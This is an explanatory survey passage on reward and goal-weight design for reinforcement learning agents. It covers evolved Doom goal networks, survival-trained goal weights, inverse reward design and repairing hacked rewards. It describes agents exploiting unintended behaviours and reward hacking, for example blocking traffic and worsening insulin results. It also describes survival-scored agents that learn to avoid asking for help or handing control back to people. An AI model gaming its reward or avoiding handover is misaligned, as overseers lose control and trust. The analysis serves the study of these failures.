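### Reading a goal network by varying its inputs

The goal network has only three inputs and three outputs, so it is easier to study than the predictor, which is too large to read directly. Ellefsen and Torresen took the best goal network from each of the two harder versions, fed it a range of plausible values for ammunition, health and kills, and recorded the weights it produced.

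In the hard version, the weights depended only on the ammunition level, not on the health or kill inputs. When ammunition was low, the network put more weight on collecting it and less on attacking. Once the agent had some bullets, the emphasis shifted to attacking. The weight on health stayed high throughout.

The rule the researchers had written made the agent's priorities depend on its health, which seems natural for an agent that can die. The evolved rule made them depend on ammunition instead, which also makes sense, since an agent without bullets gains nothing by approaching monsters. The network may not have needed a separate rule for injuries because it already gave health a high weight in every situation.

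In the version without ammunition, the network's goal weights depended only on health. When health was critically low, only health had a positive weight. Otherwise, ammunition had a positive weight too. The weight on kills stayed close to −1 in both cases.

Only health mattered here, which is not very surprising. The agent started with no bullets and couldn't find any, so its ammunition was zero for the whole game, and presumably so were its kills. Health was then the only input that varied during the search, so it was the only one the network could use. The network's response to any other ammunition level had never affected its score.

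Ellefsen and Torresen count this readability among the method's main advantages, and say the sweep let them verify that the switching was sensible. An agent whose priorities are spread through a large network lacks this advantage. With three inputs, an engineer could check a fine grid of combinations in seconds and find any that produce alarming weights, including ones the search never tried.

The sweep doesn't examine the predictor, however. The goal network doesn't receive the image, so it gives the same weights whether the nearest monster is far away or right in front of the agent, and any difference in the agent's behavior between those two cases comes from the predictor. The sweep also doesn't explain why the weights it finds led to a high score, which is far from obvious in the version without ammunition.

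### A weight on ammunition where there was none

The evolved networks gave ammunition a strongly positive weight even in a maze without any. That weight should be useless, because the agent can't collect or spend ammunition there and the measurement never changes.

Ellefsen and Torresen suggest that the weight kept the agent moving. The predictor had learned in mazes with ammunition, so it may have predicted a small gain from heading towards objects that looked a little like ammunition. Walking towards such objects would make the agent harder to hit than standing still. In an earlier version of their paper, they also say that seeking ammunition seemed to drive the agent away from enemies.

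The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The defensive goal of (1, 1, −1) also puts full weight on ammunition, so that weight alone can't explain why the goal network beat it. The clearest difference is that the goal network dropped the ammunition weight when health was critically low. If anything, this suggests that seeking ammunition becomes harmful once the agent is badly hurt. Testing the explanation would require a fixed goal of (0, 1, −1), which never puts weight on ammunition. The experiment didn't include one, and the hand-coded rule uses those weights only while health is below half.

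Another possibility is that the weight had no effect, in which case the search would not have selected against it. Its average across the whole population was strongly positive, which suggests a benefit, but networks that descend from the same ancestors can inherit a useless trait along with a useful one. The weight may also have worked through the predictor, which takes the goal weights as an input and could make different predictions about health when the ammunition weight is high. In the original game, an agent using this predictor preserved more health under the pacifist goal than under a goal of health alone (83.6 against 69.6). But that comparison changed the weights on both ammunition and kills, in a maze that contained ammunition, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

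Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ran a simpler experiment that includes the missing kind of comparison. Their simulated agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its outer score, which they call fitness, rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to the score, but the agent could not eat while thirsty.

Each of the 3,240 reward functions tested assigned a reward to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The agent learned only from these rewards, over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on hunger also penalised thirst. A thirst penalty of 0.04 gave the best results, but some reward functions made being free of thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

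The thirst penalty in the grid experiment was therefore a means to more eating, and the comparison with reward functions that ignored thirst shows that it helped. The weights on supplies in Doom's fighting goal similarly seem to be a means to more kills, though for the ammunition weight this is likely but unproven.

A weight can also make up for errors in the predictor. In the hard version, monsters survive twice as much damage as those the predictor learned from, so it may predict more kills than the agent will make. Suppose it predicts two kills where the agent will make only one. Halving the weight on kills then gives the same score as a correct prediction at full weight. The evolved networks did put less weight on attacking in the hard version, but the weights alone don't show whether attacking had become less worthwhile, the predictor overestimated its results, or both.

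Evolved weights are therefore poor evidence of what anybody values. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis distinguish the agent's internal goals from the designer's goals. They treat choosing internal goals as a search for those that best serve the designer, and argue that well-chosen internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations. A weight found this way is useful for a particular agent and environment, and can become harmful when either changes.

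A thought experiment illustrates the danger. Nobody has run it. Suppose the agent with the weights from the ammunition-free maze enters a maze where ammunition lies beside monsters. Its health is 40, which is high enough for the network to value ammunition, and its weights are (1, 1, −1). The predictor estimates that fetching the nearest ammunition will bring 10 bullets and cost 30 health, while staying away will change nothing. If the measurements are scaled as in the original Doom agent, with ammunition divided by 7.5 and health by 30, the scores are:

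- fetching the ammunition: 10 / 7.5 − 30 / 30 = 0.33
- staying away: 0

The agent goes for the ammunition and loses three quarters of its health. It also gains nothing from the bullets, because the weight of −1 on kills discourages it from using them. With weights of (0, 1, −1), fetching the ammunition would have scored −1 and the agent would have stayed away.

The predictor offers some protection, since its input includes the monsters and a predicted loss of more than 40 health would outweigh the bullets. But it predicts less than four seconds ahead, so later injuries would not count. The maze where the weight evolved had no such trade-off, so it did not reveal the problem.

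### From three weights to one score

The search replaced three hand-written weights with one, the penalty that Ellefsen and Torresen set for dying. Much can depend on that penalty. Suppose a bold agent averages 20 kills and dies in 30% of its games, while a cautious agent averages 5 kills and dies in 10%.

| Penalty for dying | Bold agent | Cautious agent | Search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | Bold |
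| 50 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | Bold |
| 100 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | Cautious |

The preference switches at a penalty of 75, so the evolved agents' caution in the hard version may come as much from the penalty as from the tougher monsters. Some caution would help even without a penalty, because dying ends the game and prevents further kills. Ellefsen and Torresen changed the monsters, the starting conditions and the penalty together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

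A single score also doesn't show how an agent earned it. An average of −20 could come from an agent that makes no kills and dies in a fifth of its games, or from one that makes 20 kills and dies in two fifths. Designers who consider one much worse than the other would have to look at kills and deaths separately.

Choosing one score is still easier than choosing weights for every situation, but a mistake in the score affects everything the search produces. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers in artificial evolution, devotes one of its four categories to fitness functions that rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. In these cases the search achieved high scores on the function as written, often in ways nobody had expected.

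The games used for the search also matter. Singh and colleagues make this explicit by defining the best reward function relative to both a fitness function and a set of environments. A goal network evolved in a version without ammunition would probably do very badly in the original game, even though kills add to the outer score in both. Its weights in the original game would be close to (1, 1, −1), unless the unfamiliar ammunition levels changed them. Dosovitskiy and Koltun found that this predictor made no kills in the original game with exactly those weights, compared with 28.9 with the fighting goal. Ellefsen and Torresen do not report moving an evolved network from one version to another.

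Games often have an outer score that is hard to dispute. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes agents whose designers wanted them to win matches. Rewards for the final result alone were too rare and too late for the agents to learn anything, so each agent also learned from internal rewards attached to the points it scored during play. The researchers trained 30 agents in parallel. When one agent's estimated chance of beating another fell below 70%, it copied the better agent's policy and internal rewards, then tried changes to the rewards. The structure resembles that of the evolved goal network, except that these agents kept learning to play while their rewards changed, whereas the Doom predictor stayed frozen.

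Winning is a convenient outer score because the rules of the game define it, but the rules of Doom don't specify how many kills offset a death. Liu and colleagues avoided that particular trade-off by rewarding their agent only for staying alive.

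## Priorities learned from a survival reward

Liu and colleagues trained a goal network to choose the weights for a weight-conditioned agent that was already trained. The only reward was one point for every step the agent stayed alive. In a small simulated world, the agent survived longer with the learned weights than with any fixed or hand-written weights they tried. Agents in this world could also ask for help, but the reward gave no credit for it, and a comparison agent trained directly on survival almost never did.

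### Training in two stages

In the first stage, a neural network learns to act under any mix of priorities. Liu and colleagues used the method from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), which trains one model for any preference a user specifies, such as whether a dialogue system should be brief or informative. For each action, the network predicts the total future reward for each objective separately, with later rewards counting less. The Doom agent's predictions, by contrast, extend less than four seconds ahead.

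In the second stage, they freeze this network and train the goal network. At every step, the two networks together choose an action:

w = e(s)

a = the action with the highest value of w · Q(s, a, w)

Here s is the current situation, e is the goal network and w is the list of weights it produces. Q is the frozen network's list of predicted totals, and w · Q is their weighted sum. Because the weights are always positive and add up to one, the goal network can give an objective almost no priority but can't turn the agent against it, whereas the evolved Doom networks did turn their agents against kills.

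The outer score is a reward of 1 for each step the agent survives and 0 for the step that ends the episode. Another network, the critic, learns to estimate how much of this reward will follow if the agent uses given weights in a given situation. Training then adjusts the goal network towards weights for which the critic predicts more reward.

Liu and colleagues call the learned function from situations to weights an "emotional preference". The name refers to the psychologist Agnes Moors's goal-directed theory of emotion, in which several goals compete for control of behaviour and emotional episodes tend to involve the most valued ones. They don't claim that they have modelled human emotion as a whole or that the agent feels anything, and they don't label sets of weights as emotions such as fear. The goal network has no memory. It often keeps similar weights for two or three steps in a row,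 but they don't call this emotional inertia. Questions about designer intent can use the term "goal weights" for the same thing.

### A world of fruit and batteries

The main experiment uses a 3 by 3 grid with one fruit tree and one battery box, both in random positions that the agent can see. The tree holds one to four fruits and the box one to three batteries. The agent can move in four directions, collect something or ask for help. It starts with 6 units of energy, and every action uses one.

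The frozen agent learned from two kinds of reward:

- **Achievement:** each fruit earns 5 points, and running out of energy loses 10.
- **Energy:** each action loses 1 point. Collecting a battery refills the agent's energy, minus the unit the action uses, and earns twice the increase.

The episode ends when the energy runs out. It also ends if the agent asks for help, however much energy is left.

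The table compares the learned weights with several alternatives over 200,000 episodes. The survival agent has no goal weights because it learned its actions directly from the survival reward. Fixed weights are listed with achievement first and energy second. The ± figures are standard deviations across episodes.

| Agent | Steps survived | Episodes with a request for help | Fruits collected |
|---|---|---|---|
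| Survival agent | 16.00 ± 4.08 | 3% | 0.09 |
| Learned weights | 14.97 ± 4.18 | 64% | 1.37 |
| Hand-written battery rule | 14.53 ± 4.11 | 100% | 1.24 |
| Best fixed weights (0.5, 0.5) | 12.88 ± 4.34 | 100% | 1.75 |
| Energy alone (0, 1) | 11.98 ± 4.06 | 100% | 0.43 |
| Hand-written energy rule | 11.81 ± 5.21 | 90% | 1.47 |

The survival agent appears to have reached the maximum episode length. Six units of energy last six steps, and each battery adds five more if the agent collects it with its last unit. An episode can therefore last up to 11, 16 or 21 steps with one, two or three batteries. If each number of batteries is equally likely, the average maximum is 16 and the standard deviation is 4.08, which matches the survival agent's results. Much of the spread in the table is thus probably due to variation in the number of batteries in the box.

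The learned weights came within about one step of that maximum and beat the best fixed weights by 2.09 steps. The battery rule achieved 1.65 steps of that gain by putting all the weight on energy while any battery remained and all of it on achievement afterwards. A designer who understood this world could therefore get most of the benefit without training a goal network. But changing the weights during an episode helps only if they respond to the right feature of the situation. The energy rule, which put a weight of 0.9 on energy when the agent had three units or fewer and 0.9 on achievement otherwise, did worse than the best fixed weights.

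### Why a survival score led to fruit picking

The goal network learned something close to the battery rule. In 1,000 test episodes, it gave achievement nearly all the weight in about 18% of situations, and no battery was left in 93.3% of those situations. Giving weight to achievement seems odd at first, because fruit adds nothing to the survival score.

The likely reason is that, when only energy counts, the frozen agent does best to end the episode by asking for help once the batteries are gone, because every further action loses energy reward. If it collected the last battery with its last unit of energy and then asked for help at once, it would survive 7, 12 or 17 steps, an average of 12. Its actual average was 11.98. It seems to have been asking for help with five units of energy left, which made the episode four steps shorter than it could have been.

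Switching the weight to achievement gives the agent a reason to carry on. If this explanation is right, the achievement weight is a means to survival, as the ammunition weight in Doom may have been.

Liu and colleagues present the extra fruit as a sign that the learned weights organise several kinds of behaviour, whereas the survival agent pursues only one. This describes the agent's behaviour fairly, but fruit collection fell during the goal network's training before levelling off, and the score would be just as high without any fruit. A designer who wanted the agent to collect fruit could not be sure that it would keep doing so with further training.

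### Help that earns nothing

The frozen agent asked for help in nearly every episode under all eleven fixed settings that Liu and colleagues tested. The rate fell to 64% with learned weights, and the survival agent asked in only 3% of episodes.

The frozen agent has reasons to ask for help, since help can spare it the penalty for running out of energy or stop further losses of energy reward. The survival score includes neither the penalty nor the energy reward. Under that score, asking for help gives up every step that the remaining energy would have allowed, so the agent loses four steps if it asks with five units left and one step if it asks with two. Asking on the last unit loses no steps, because the episode is about to end anyway, but it gains none either, so the survival agent never had a reason to ask.

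Liu and colleagues' result suggests that an agent trained on an outer score can learn to avoid an option its designers supplied, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. The owner of a real robot would presumably want it to call for help before its battery died, but a call on the last unit of energy and a dead battery earn the same survival score. The same problem could affect any option that ends an episode, such as handing control back to a person, if the score counts only how long the agent keeps running.

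Adding a bonus for asking would not necessarily fix this. If the designers want the agent to call with three units left, so that somebody has time to arrive, the agent gives up two steps by calling then. A bonus of 3 points would outweigh that loss, but the agent would do even better by surviving those two steps and collecting the same bonus on its last unit. The bonus would have to shrink as the energy ran down, so the designers would again be setting a trade-off by hand.

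### A third objective

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 4 by 4 grid with two fruit trees, one battery box and a danger zone. The agent started with 9 units of energy and had safety as a third objective. Entering the centre of the zone ended the episode, and entering any other part ended it half the time. The table lists the fixed weights in the order achievement, energy, safety.

| Agent | Steps survived | Episodes with a request for help | Fruits collected | Steps in danger zone |
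|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival agent | 16.26 ± 9.04 | 64% | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Learned weights | 14.81 ± 9.56 | 59% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Hand-written battery rule | 14.39 ± 9.44 | 64% | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| Best fixed weights (0, 1, 0) | 14.24 ± 9.15 | 53% | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The order stayed the same, but the learned weights' lead over the best fixed weights shrank to 0.57 steps. Individual episodes varied much more, partly because survival in the danger zone was a matter of chance.

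The survival agent asked for help in 64% of these episodes, so training on survival doesn't always produce an agent that rarely asks. The figures don't show how much energy it had left when it asked. If it was usually on its last unit, asking didn't lower its score, and the 3% in the smaller world may partly reflect an arbitrary choice between equally good final actions. In both worlds, though, asking didn't raise the agent's score.

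Time in the danger zone rose while the goal network was learning. Liu and colleagues caution against calling this a safety failure, because batteries can lie inside the zone and may be worth the risk. But the survival agent lived longer, collected slightly more batteries (1.18 against 1.14) and spent less time in danger. So at least some of the exposure under the learned weights was unnecessary for survival.

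### Does a frozen agent protect its designers' intent?

The goal network can only choose among the frozen agent's behaviours, so it can't obtain the best action in a situation where no weights would produce it. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why the learned weights fell short of the survival agent, and derive a limit on the shortfall in a simplified setting:

shortfall ≤ γ / (1 − γ) × mismatch × value of the best policy

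Here γ is again the discount factor. The mismatch is the distance between the best policy's choices and the closest ones available through the frozen agent, measured in the situation where they differ most. If the frozen agent can match the best policy in every situation, both the mismatch and the shortfall are zero.

Outside that case, the bound is little help in estimating the shortfall. If the best policy and the frozen agent each pick one definite action, the mismatch in any situation is either 0 or 2. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, a single unmatched situation raises the bound to 198 times the value of the best policy. The real shortfall can't exceed the best policy's value, because the survival reward is never negative. Liu and colleagues predict that a frozen agent with a wider range of behaviours would narrow the gap, but leave testing this to future work.

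The same restriction might seem to protect designer intent, because designers could check the frozen agent under many different weights before training a goal network that couldn't invent new actions. Liu and colleagues prove that if the frozen agent takes the same action in some situation whatever the weights, it will also take that action under the goal network.

That protection fails once other weights produce a different action. The frozen agent practically always asked for help under the eleven fixed settings, but under the goal network it finished 36% of episodes without asking, with no retraining. Testing only the fixed settings would have missed this behaviour, because the goal network changed the weights partway through an episode and so combined familiar actions in a way that no fixed setting had.

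The goal network can also exploit situations the frozen agent was poorly trained for. In the larger world, the goal network sometimes put all the weight on energy when no batteries were left. With those weights fixed, the frozen agent tended to ask for help soon after taking the last battery, so it had little practice at continuing with low energy. Some of the agent's responses in these situations prolonged survival, and the goal network learned to exploit them. Someone reading the weights would think the agent was looking for energy, even though none was available.

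Liu and colleagues cite this as an example of learned weights exploiting something the designers didn't intend. They also warn that a goal network may exploit any unsafe behaviour the frozen agent has learned. Their suggested safeguards include a minimum weight on safety in risky situations, a block on certain actions and a human override. The minimum weight would help only if the frozen agent responded sensibly to it, which it failed to do with the energy weight. Blocking an action doesn't depend on the weights working as intended, but the designers would have to know in advance which actions to block.

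### Other ways to change weights during a task

Researchers had already let weights depend on the situation. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) compares a small set of learned skills to piano keys and combines them into "chords" by weighting the goals behind them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that this lets an agent avoid something at first and move towards it later, which a fixed set of weights doesn't allow.

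*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams. A user sets fixed weights for the team, and a controller gives each agent its own weights at every step, based on what that agent has observed. The policy that chooses the actions takes these individual weights as an input and keeps learning alongside the controller, whereas Liu and colleagues froze their action-choosing network before training their goal network.

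During training, a critic estimates how much each agent's action contributed to each team objective by comparing it with the agent's likely alternatives while keeping its teammates' actions the same. The individual weights determine how much the policy learns from each contribution. The agents then play again with the updated policy, and the team weights determine how the new results are scored. The controller adjusts the individual weights to make the policy's updates more useful to the team.

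Xia and Herrmann tested this on four simple tasks in which two or three simulated particles had to coordinate while saving energy. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of expected utility, which is performance averaged over different user preferences.

| Task | No individual weights | Fixed individual weights | Weights that change at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 39.85 ± 0.08 | 40.02 ± 0.32 | 40.14 ± 0.25 |
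| Formation | 45.76 ± 0.20 | 45.85 ± 0.19 | 46.03 ± 0.25 |
| Line | 43.64 ± 0.33 | 43.71 ± 0.26 | 43.74 ± 0.26 |
| Reference | 50.67 ± 0.18 | 50.81 ± 0.14 | 50.85 ± 0.21 |

Changing weights had the highest average on every task, but beat fixed individual weights by at most 0.18. Xia and Herrmann argue that the changes help most in Spread, where the agents must keep adjusting to one another as they cover a set of landmarks. On this measure, however, the largest gain over fixed weights was in Formation, which they describe as having simple and stable coordination needs. The differences are too small to show which task benefits most.

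The outer score matters more for designer intent. It uses the user's own weights on both objectives, so the controller has an incentive to preserve anything the user weighted, whereas the survival score gave no incentive to preserve fruit picking or requests for help. However, designers can't check a finished set of behaviours before the controller starts learning. Xia and Herrmann also train a separate policy for each set of team weights, so a user with new priorities must choose among the existing policies or train another.

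An agent could instead infer which priorities suit its current conditions. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Cao, Quan and colleagues that does this with variational inference, a way of approximating probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly. Liu and colleagues object that the method doesn't clearly define the objectives and starting assumptions that guide the inference. Without a clear standard, designers can't tell whether the agent has inferred the right priorities, whereas a survival score is at least explicit, even when it omits things they care about.

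### Rules that stay the same

Both 2026 studies are preprints, and their experiments use small simulated worlds. The agents in the survival study also see the position of every object, which a household robot could not. Neither study reports testing whether the learned weights still work when the rules change after training. Liu and colleagues warn that the goal network may produce unsuitable weights in unfamiliar situations, and that their results don't establish safe behaviour under arbitrary distribution shifts.

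One such test could change the help action after training so that asking recharges the agent and lets the episode continue. An agent could then survive indefinitely by asking whenever its energy ran low. But the survival agent from the small grid was trained where asking early always meant surviving for fewer steps. Without further training, it would probably keep avoiding help and run out of energy after about 16 steps.

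## Inferring the weights from what designers write and prefer

The survival agent was trained to maximize the one score its designers wrote, exactly as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should instead treat a written goal as evidence about what its designer wants. The method starts from hand-written goal weights and infers which other weights the designer might have meant, given the environment the original weights were written for. Other methods start from people's choices between pairs of runs. Both approaches usually leave some weights undetermined, so the agent needs a sensible way to act without knowing them.

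### Written weights as evidence

Because designers usually adjust their weights until the agent behaves well in training, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given set of weights the better the resulting behaviour serves the real goal in the training environment. Bayes' rule turns this assumption into a probability for each candidate goal:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

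- v is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w is a candidate for the weights they intended.
- P(w) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before anyone looks at v. P(w | v) is the posterior, its probability afterwards.
- φ(v) lists the average total of each measurement when the agent follows v in the training environment. The weighted sum w · φ(v) is how good that behaviour is if w is the real goal.
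- β is how reliably the designer picks good weights. If it is 0, the written weights carry no information.
- Z(w) adds up exp(β × w · φ(u)) over every set of weights u that the designer could have written, so it accounts for how well the alternatives would have served w.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the results by their sum gives probabilities.

Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each alternative u requires working out what the agent would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternatives. The other treats the written weights as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times, so a more reliable designer counts as having given more demonstrations.

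The formula scores written weights by the behaviour they produce, which helps when a weight is only a means to an end. The Doom agent made more kills when its goal also valued supplies, so a designer who wanted only kills would do well to write the general fighting goal, (0.5, 0.5, 1). Under the formula, "kills alone" would remain a likely reading of those weights. But this works only if φ(v) describes the real, short-sighted agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a nearly optimal agent, which would have made the most kills with (0, 0, 1).

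### A world without lava

Their main example is a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and never thinks of lava. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

In the training world, the robot can reach the target by crossing 6 cells of dirt or 4 cells of grass. The designer sets weights of −1 per cell of dirt, −3 per cell of grass and 0 per cell of lava, written as (−1, −3, 0). The dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −12, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose the designer's only alternative was (−1, −1, 0), which would have sent the robot over the grass. Suppose also that β is 1 and that four candidate goals are equally likely beforehand.

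| Intended weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance of writing (−1, −3, 0) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 32% |
| (−1, −3, −5) | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 32% |
| (−1, −3, 5) | −6 | −12 | 99.8% | 32% |
| (−1, −1, 0) | −6 | −4 | 11.9% | 4% |

The written weights are strong evidence that grass is worse than dirt, since a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have written something else. But they give no evidence about lava, because the first three candidates agree on the value of each training route. Those candidates therefore stay equally probable, and the true weight for lava is no more likely to be the 0 the designer wrote than −5 or 5.

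Two of these candidates have lava weights that the designer could not have written. The method allows this because, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out, the possible intended rewards need not match the rewards a designer can choose from.

### Planning for the worst plausible weights

Now the robot enters a world with lava. It can cross 2 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, or take a detour over 7 cells of dirt.

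| Intended weights | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | −2 | −7 |
| (−1, −3, −5) | −12 | −7 |
| (−1, −3, 5) | 8 | −7 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | −2 | −7 |
| Average, weighted by posterior | −2 | −7 |
| Worst case | −12 | −7 |

A robot that follows the written weights drives through the lava. So does a robot that averages over the posterior, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that averaging is always equivalent to planning with the mean weights, which discards the uncertainty the method has just computed. They have the robot plan for the worst case instead. It samples weights from the posterior, finds each route's lowest score under any of the samples, and picks the route whose lowest score is highest, which here is the detour.

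Worst-case planning depends on the reference point used for the scores. If the robot measured both routes relative to the lava route, that route would score 0 under every candidate and the detour would score −5, 5, −15 and −5. The detour's worst case would be −15, so the robot would drive into the lava, even though the ranking of the two routes under each candidate is unchanged. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring scores relative to what the robot would have collected in training. Here, that gives a worst case of −6 for the lava and −1 for the detour. They expect the best reference point to vary by situation.

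The robot can also apply the worst case to each step separately, so that one sampled set of weights penalizes the lava and another penalizes some other unfamiliar terrain. This was substantially more robust in their tests. With a limited number of samples, the robot may not have one that penalizes every unfamiliar terrain.

### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using the method entered lava with how often a robot that took the written reward literally did.

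In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had never encountered any, as in the example above. A second version had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written weights literally could therefore head straight for the lava. With the inference, the robot allowed for the possibility that the designer had meant the other sensor's readings, so it favoured a target that both sensors recognised.

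In the other two versions, the robot had no lava indicator but received 50 numbers describing each cell, with a different typical pattern for each terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the experimenters fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, the robot classified each cell as target, dirt or grass and then looked up the reward for that terrain.

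The robot that inferred its weights entered lava less often than the literal one. It did nearly as well with the 50 raw numbers as in the simpler versions, although nobody had told it that lava existed. Lava's pattern was unusual, and many weights that fitted the known terrains would have penalised it. The version with a classifier was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target before the reward was applied.

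These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about real designers, because nobody wrote weights for a task they cared about. The written weights in the first two versions were random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with people for future work.

### From a choice to a change in the weights

Some people would find it easier to say which of two runs they prefer than to write any weights. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people usually choose the run with the higher score but sometimes don't, and that mistakes are rarer when the scores are further apart:

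chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. With a lead of 1 point it is 73%, and with a lead of 3 points it is 95%. Learning adjusts the weights to make the choices people actually made more probable. For a weighted sum, a single step of this adjustment is

new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − predicted chance of the choice) × (measurement in chosen run − measurement in rejected run)

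Take the two Doom actions from earlier, A with (2, 2, 1) and B with (1, −3, 2), and an agent that currently values kills alone. B leads by 1 point, so the model gives a 27% chance that a person will prefer A. The person does prefer A. With a step size of 0.1:

| | Ammunition | Health | Kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A minus B | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Change (0.1 × 0.73 × difference) | +0.07 | +0.37 | −0.07 |
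| New weight | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

A now leads by 0.97 points, and the predicted chance of preferring it has risen to 73%. Most of the change was in the weight on health, where the two actions differed most. The weight on kills fell, even though the person may have chosen A only for its health and might have liked it more with more kills.

If both runs have the same value for some measurement, the difference is 0 and that measurement's weight doesn't change. A thousand comparisons of runs without lava would leave the weight on lava where it started, and an agent that keeps only one set of weights would have no record that this weight was a guess. Chatbot developers use the same choice model to fit reward models to human ratings.

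### Repairing a reward that already fails in training

Inverse reward design assumes that the written weights worked well in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object that this is often false. In the traffic task of Pan and colleagues, for example, cars blocked the slip road even during training. Inverse reward design would therefore treat the blocking as evidence of what the designer wanted.

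Their method starts from the written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. An agent trains on the current reward, and a teacher compares its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If the written reward is higher for the run the teacher prefers, the method is designed to leave the reward unchanged. If it is higher for the run the teacher rejects, the method is designed to favor lowering that run's reward over raising the other's. This reflects the view of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that reward hacking mostly happens when a designer has made something too rewarding. The agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

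They tested this on four tasks previously used to study reward hacking: pandemic restrictions, motorway traffic, insulin doses for diabetes, and a grid world where an agent has to water tomatoes. In every task except traffic, the method did significantly better at some stage than every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative significantly beat it in any task. Its agents also ended up better than the reference policy, so the examples used for comparison didn't have to be very good.

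That makes a flawed written reward useful even when it leads to bad behaviour. But the labels were simulated from the true reward, and each result averages only three training runs. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the true results worse, so some exploitable errors must have remained.

### Whose preferences the newer agents learned

Comparisons can also help an agent handle several objectives at once. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) train a model that predicts a separate reward for each objective. The teacher compares two short clips under stated weights, such as 70% for electricity costs and 30% for battery life. The choice model is the one above, but the weights are known and training adjusts the predicted rewards.

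The method learns what the weights apply to. It produces a weight-conditioned agent, and somebody still has to set the weights when the agent is in use. The teacher was a program that computed each answer from the true rewards. In each round of feedback, it compared 300 pairs of clips under 10 sets of weights, for a total of 3,000 answers, far more than most people would be willing to give.

Mu and colleagues compared this agent with one trained directly on the true rewards. The two had similar average performance across different weights in three small benchmark games, but the preference-trained agent did better in simulations of energy storage and motorway driving. Mu and colleagues attribute this advantage to the flexibility of preferences. However, the scripted answers came from the same true rewards, so they added no information about the goal that the other agent lacked. The advantage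 more likely came from easier training. On the motorway task, the agent trained on the true rewards improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, handle disagreement among teachers by learning a separate reward model for each teacher and training a set of policies that each weight the teachers differently. These weights don't come from the feedback either; a user picks whichever policy suits them.

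In four simulated control tasks, scripted teachers disagreed about things like speed and energy use. Methods that combined all the feedback into one reward made almost no progress. They may have trailed Adikari and colleagues' method partly because the scoring used the best available policy for each teacher, and they had only one policy while Adikari and colleagues' method had six. A version of Mu and colleagues' method that also had six policies is a fairer comparison. Adikari and colleagues' method had a clearly higher hypervolume than that version in one task, a simulated hopping robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million), and the two were within one standard deviation of each other in the other three.

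Adikari and colleagues also ran a small test with human answers, which two of them provided. One teacher was told to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and each judged 200 pairs of clips in under half an hour. Training on the first teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, while training on the second's alone produced a low crouch that covered less ground. Half an hour of human judgement was enough to shape behaviour visibly, but the teachers knew the method and were following an assigned goal.

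In a user study in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose AI-generated magazine covers by giving feedback on the balance between realism and vivid colour. The participants were independent, but the researchers had specified the editorial goal they were working towards. Such a study can test whether people manage to steer a system to a known target, but not whether the system would have discovered what they themselves wanted.

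### When people don't choose as the model assumes

Scripted teachers usually follow the rule that the learning method assumes, or something close to it, so good results with them don't show that the rule fits people. Adikari and colleagues reversed up to 15% of their scripted teachers' answers at random, and the agent still performed reasonably well. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as answers accumulate, but a consistent bias remains. If people always choose the livelier clip because slow movement looks clumsy, more answers will only narrow the method's estimate around the wrong weights.

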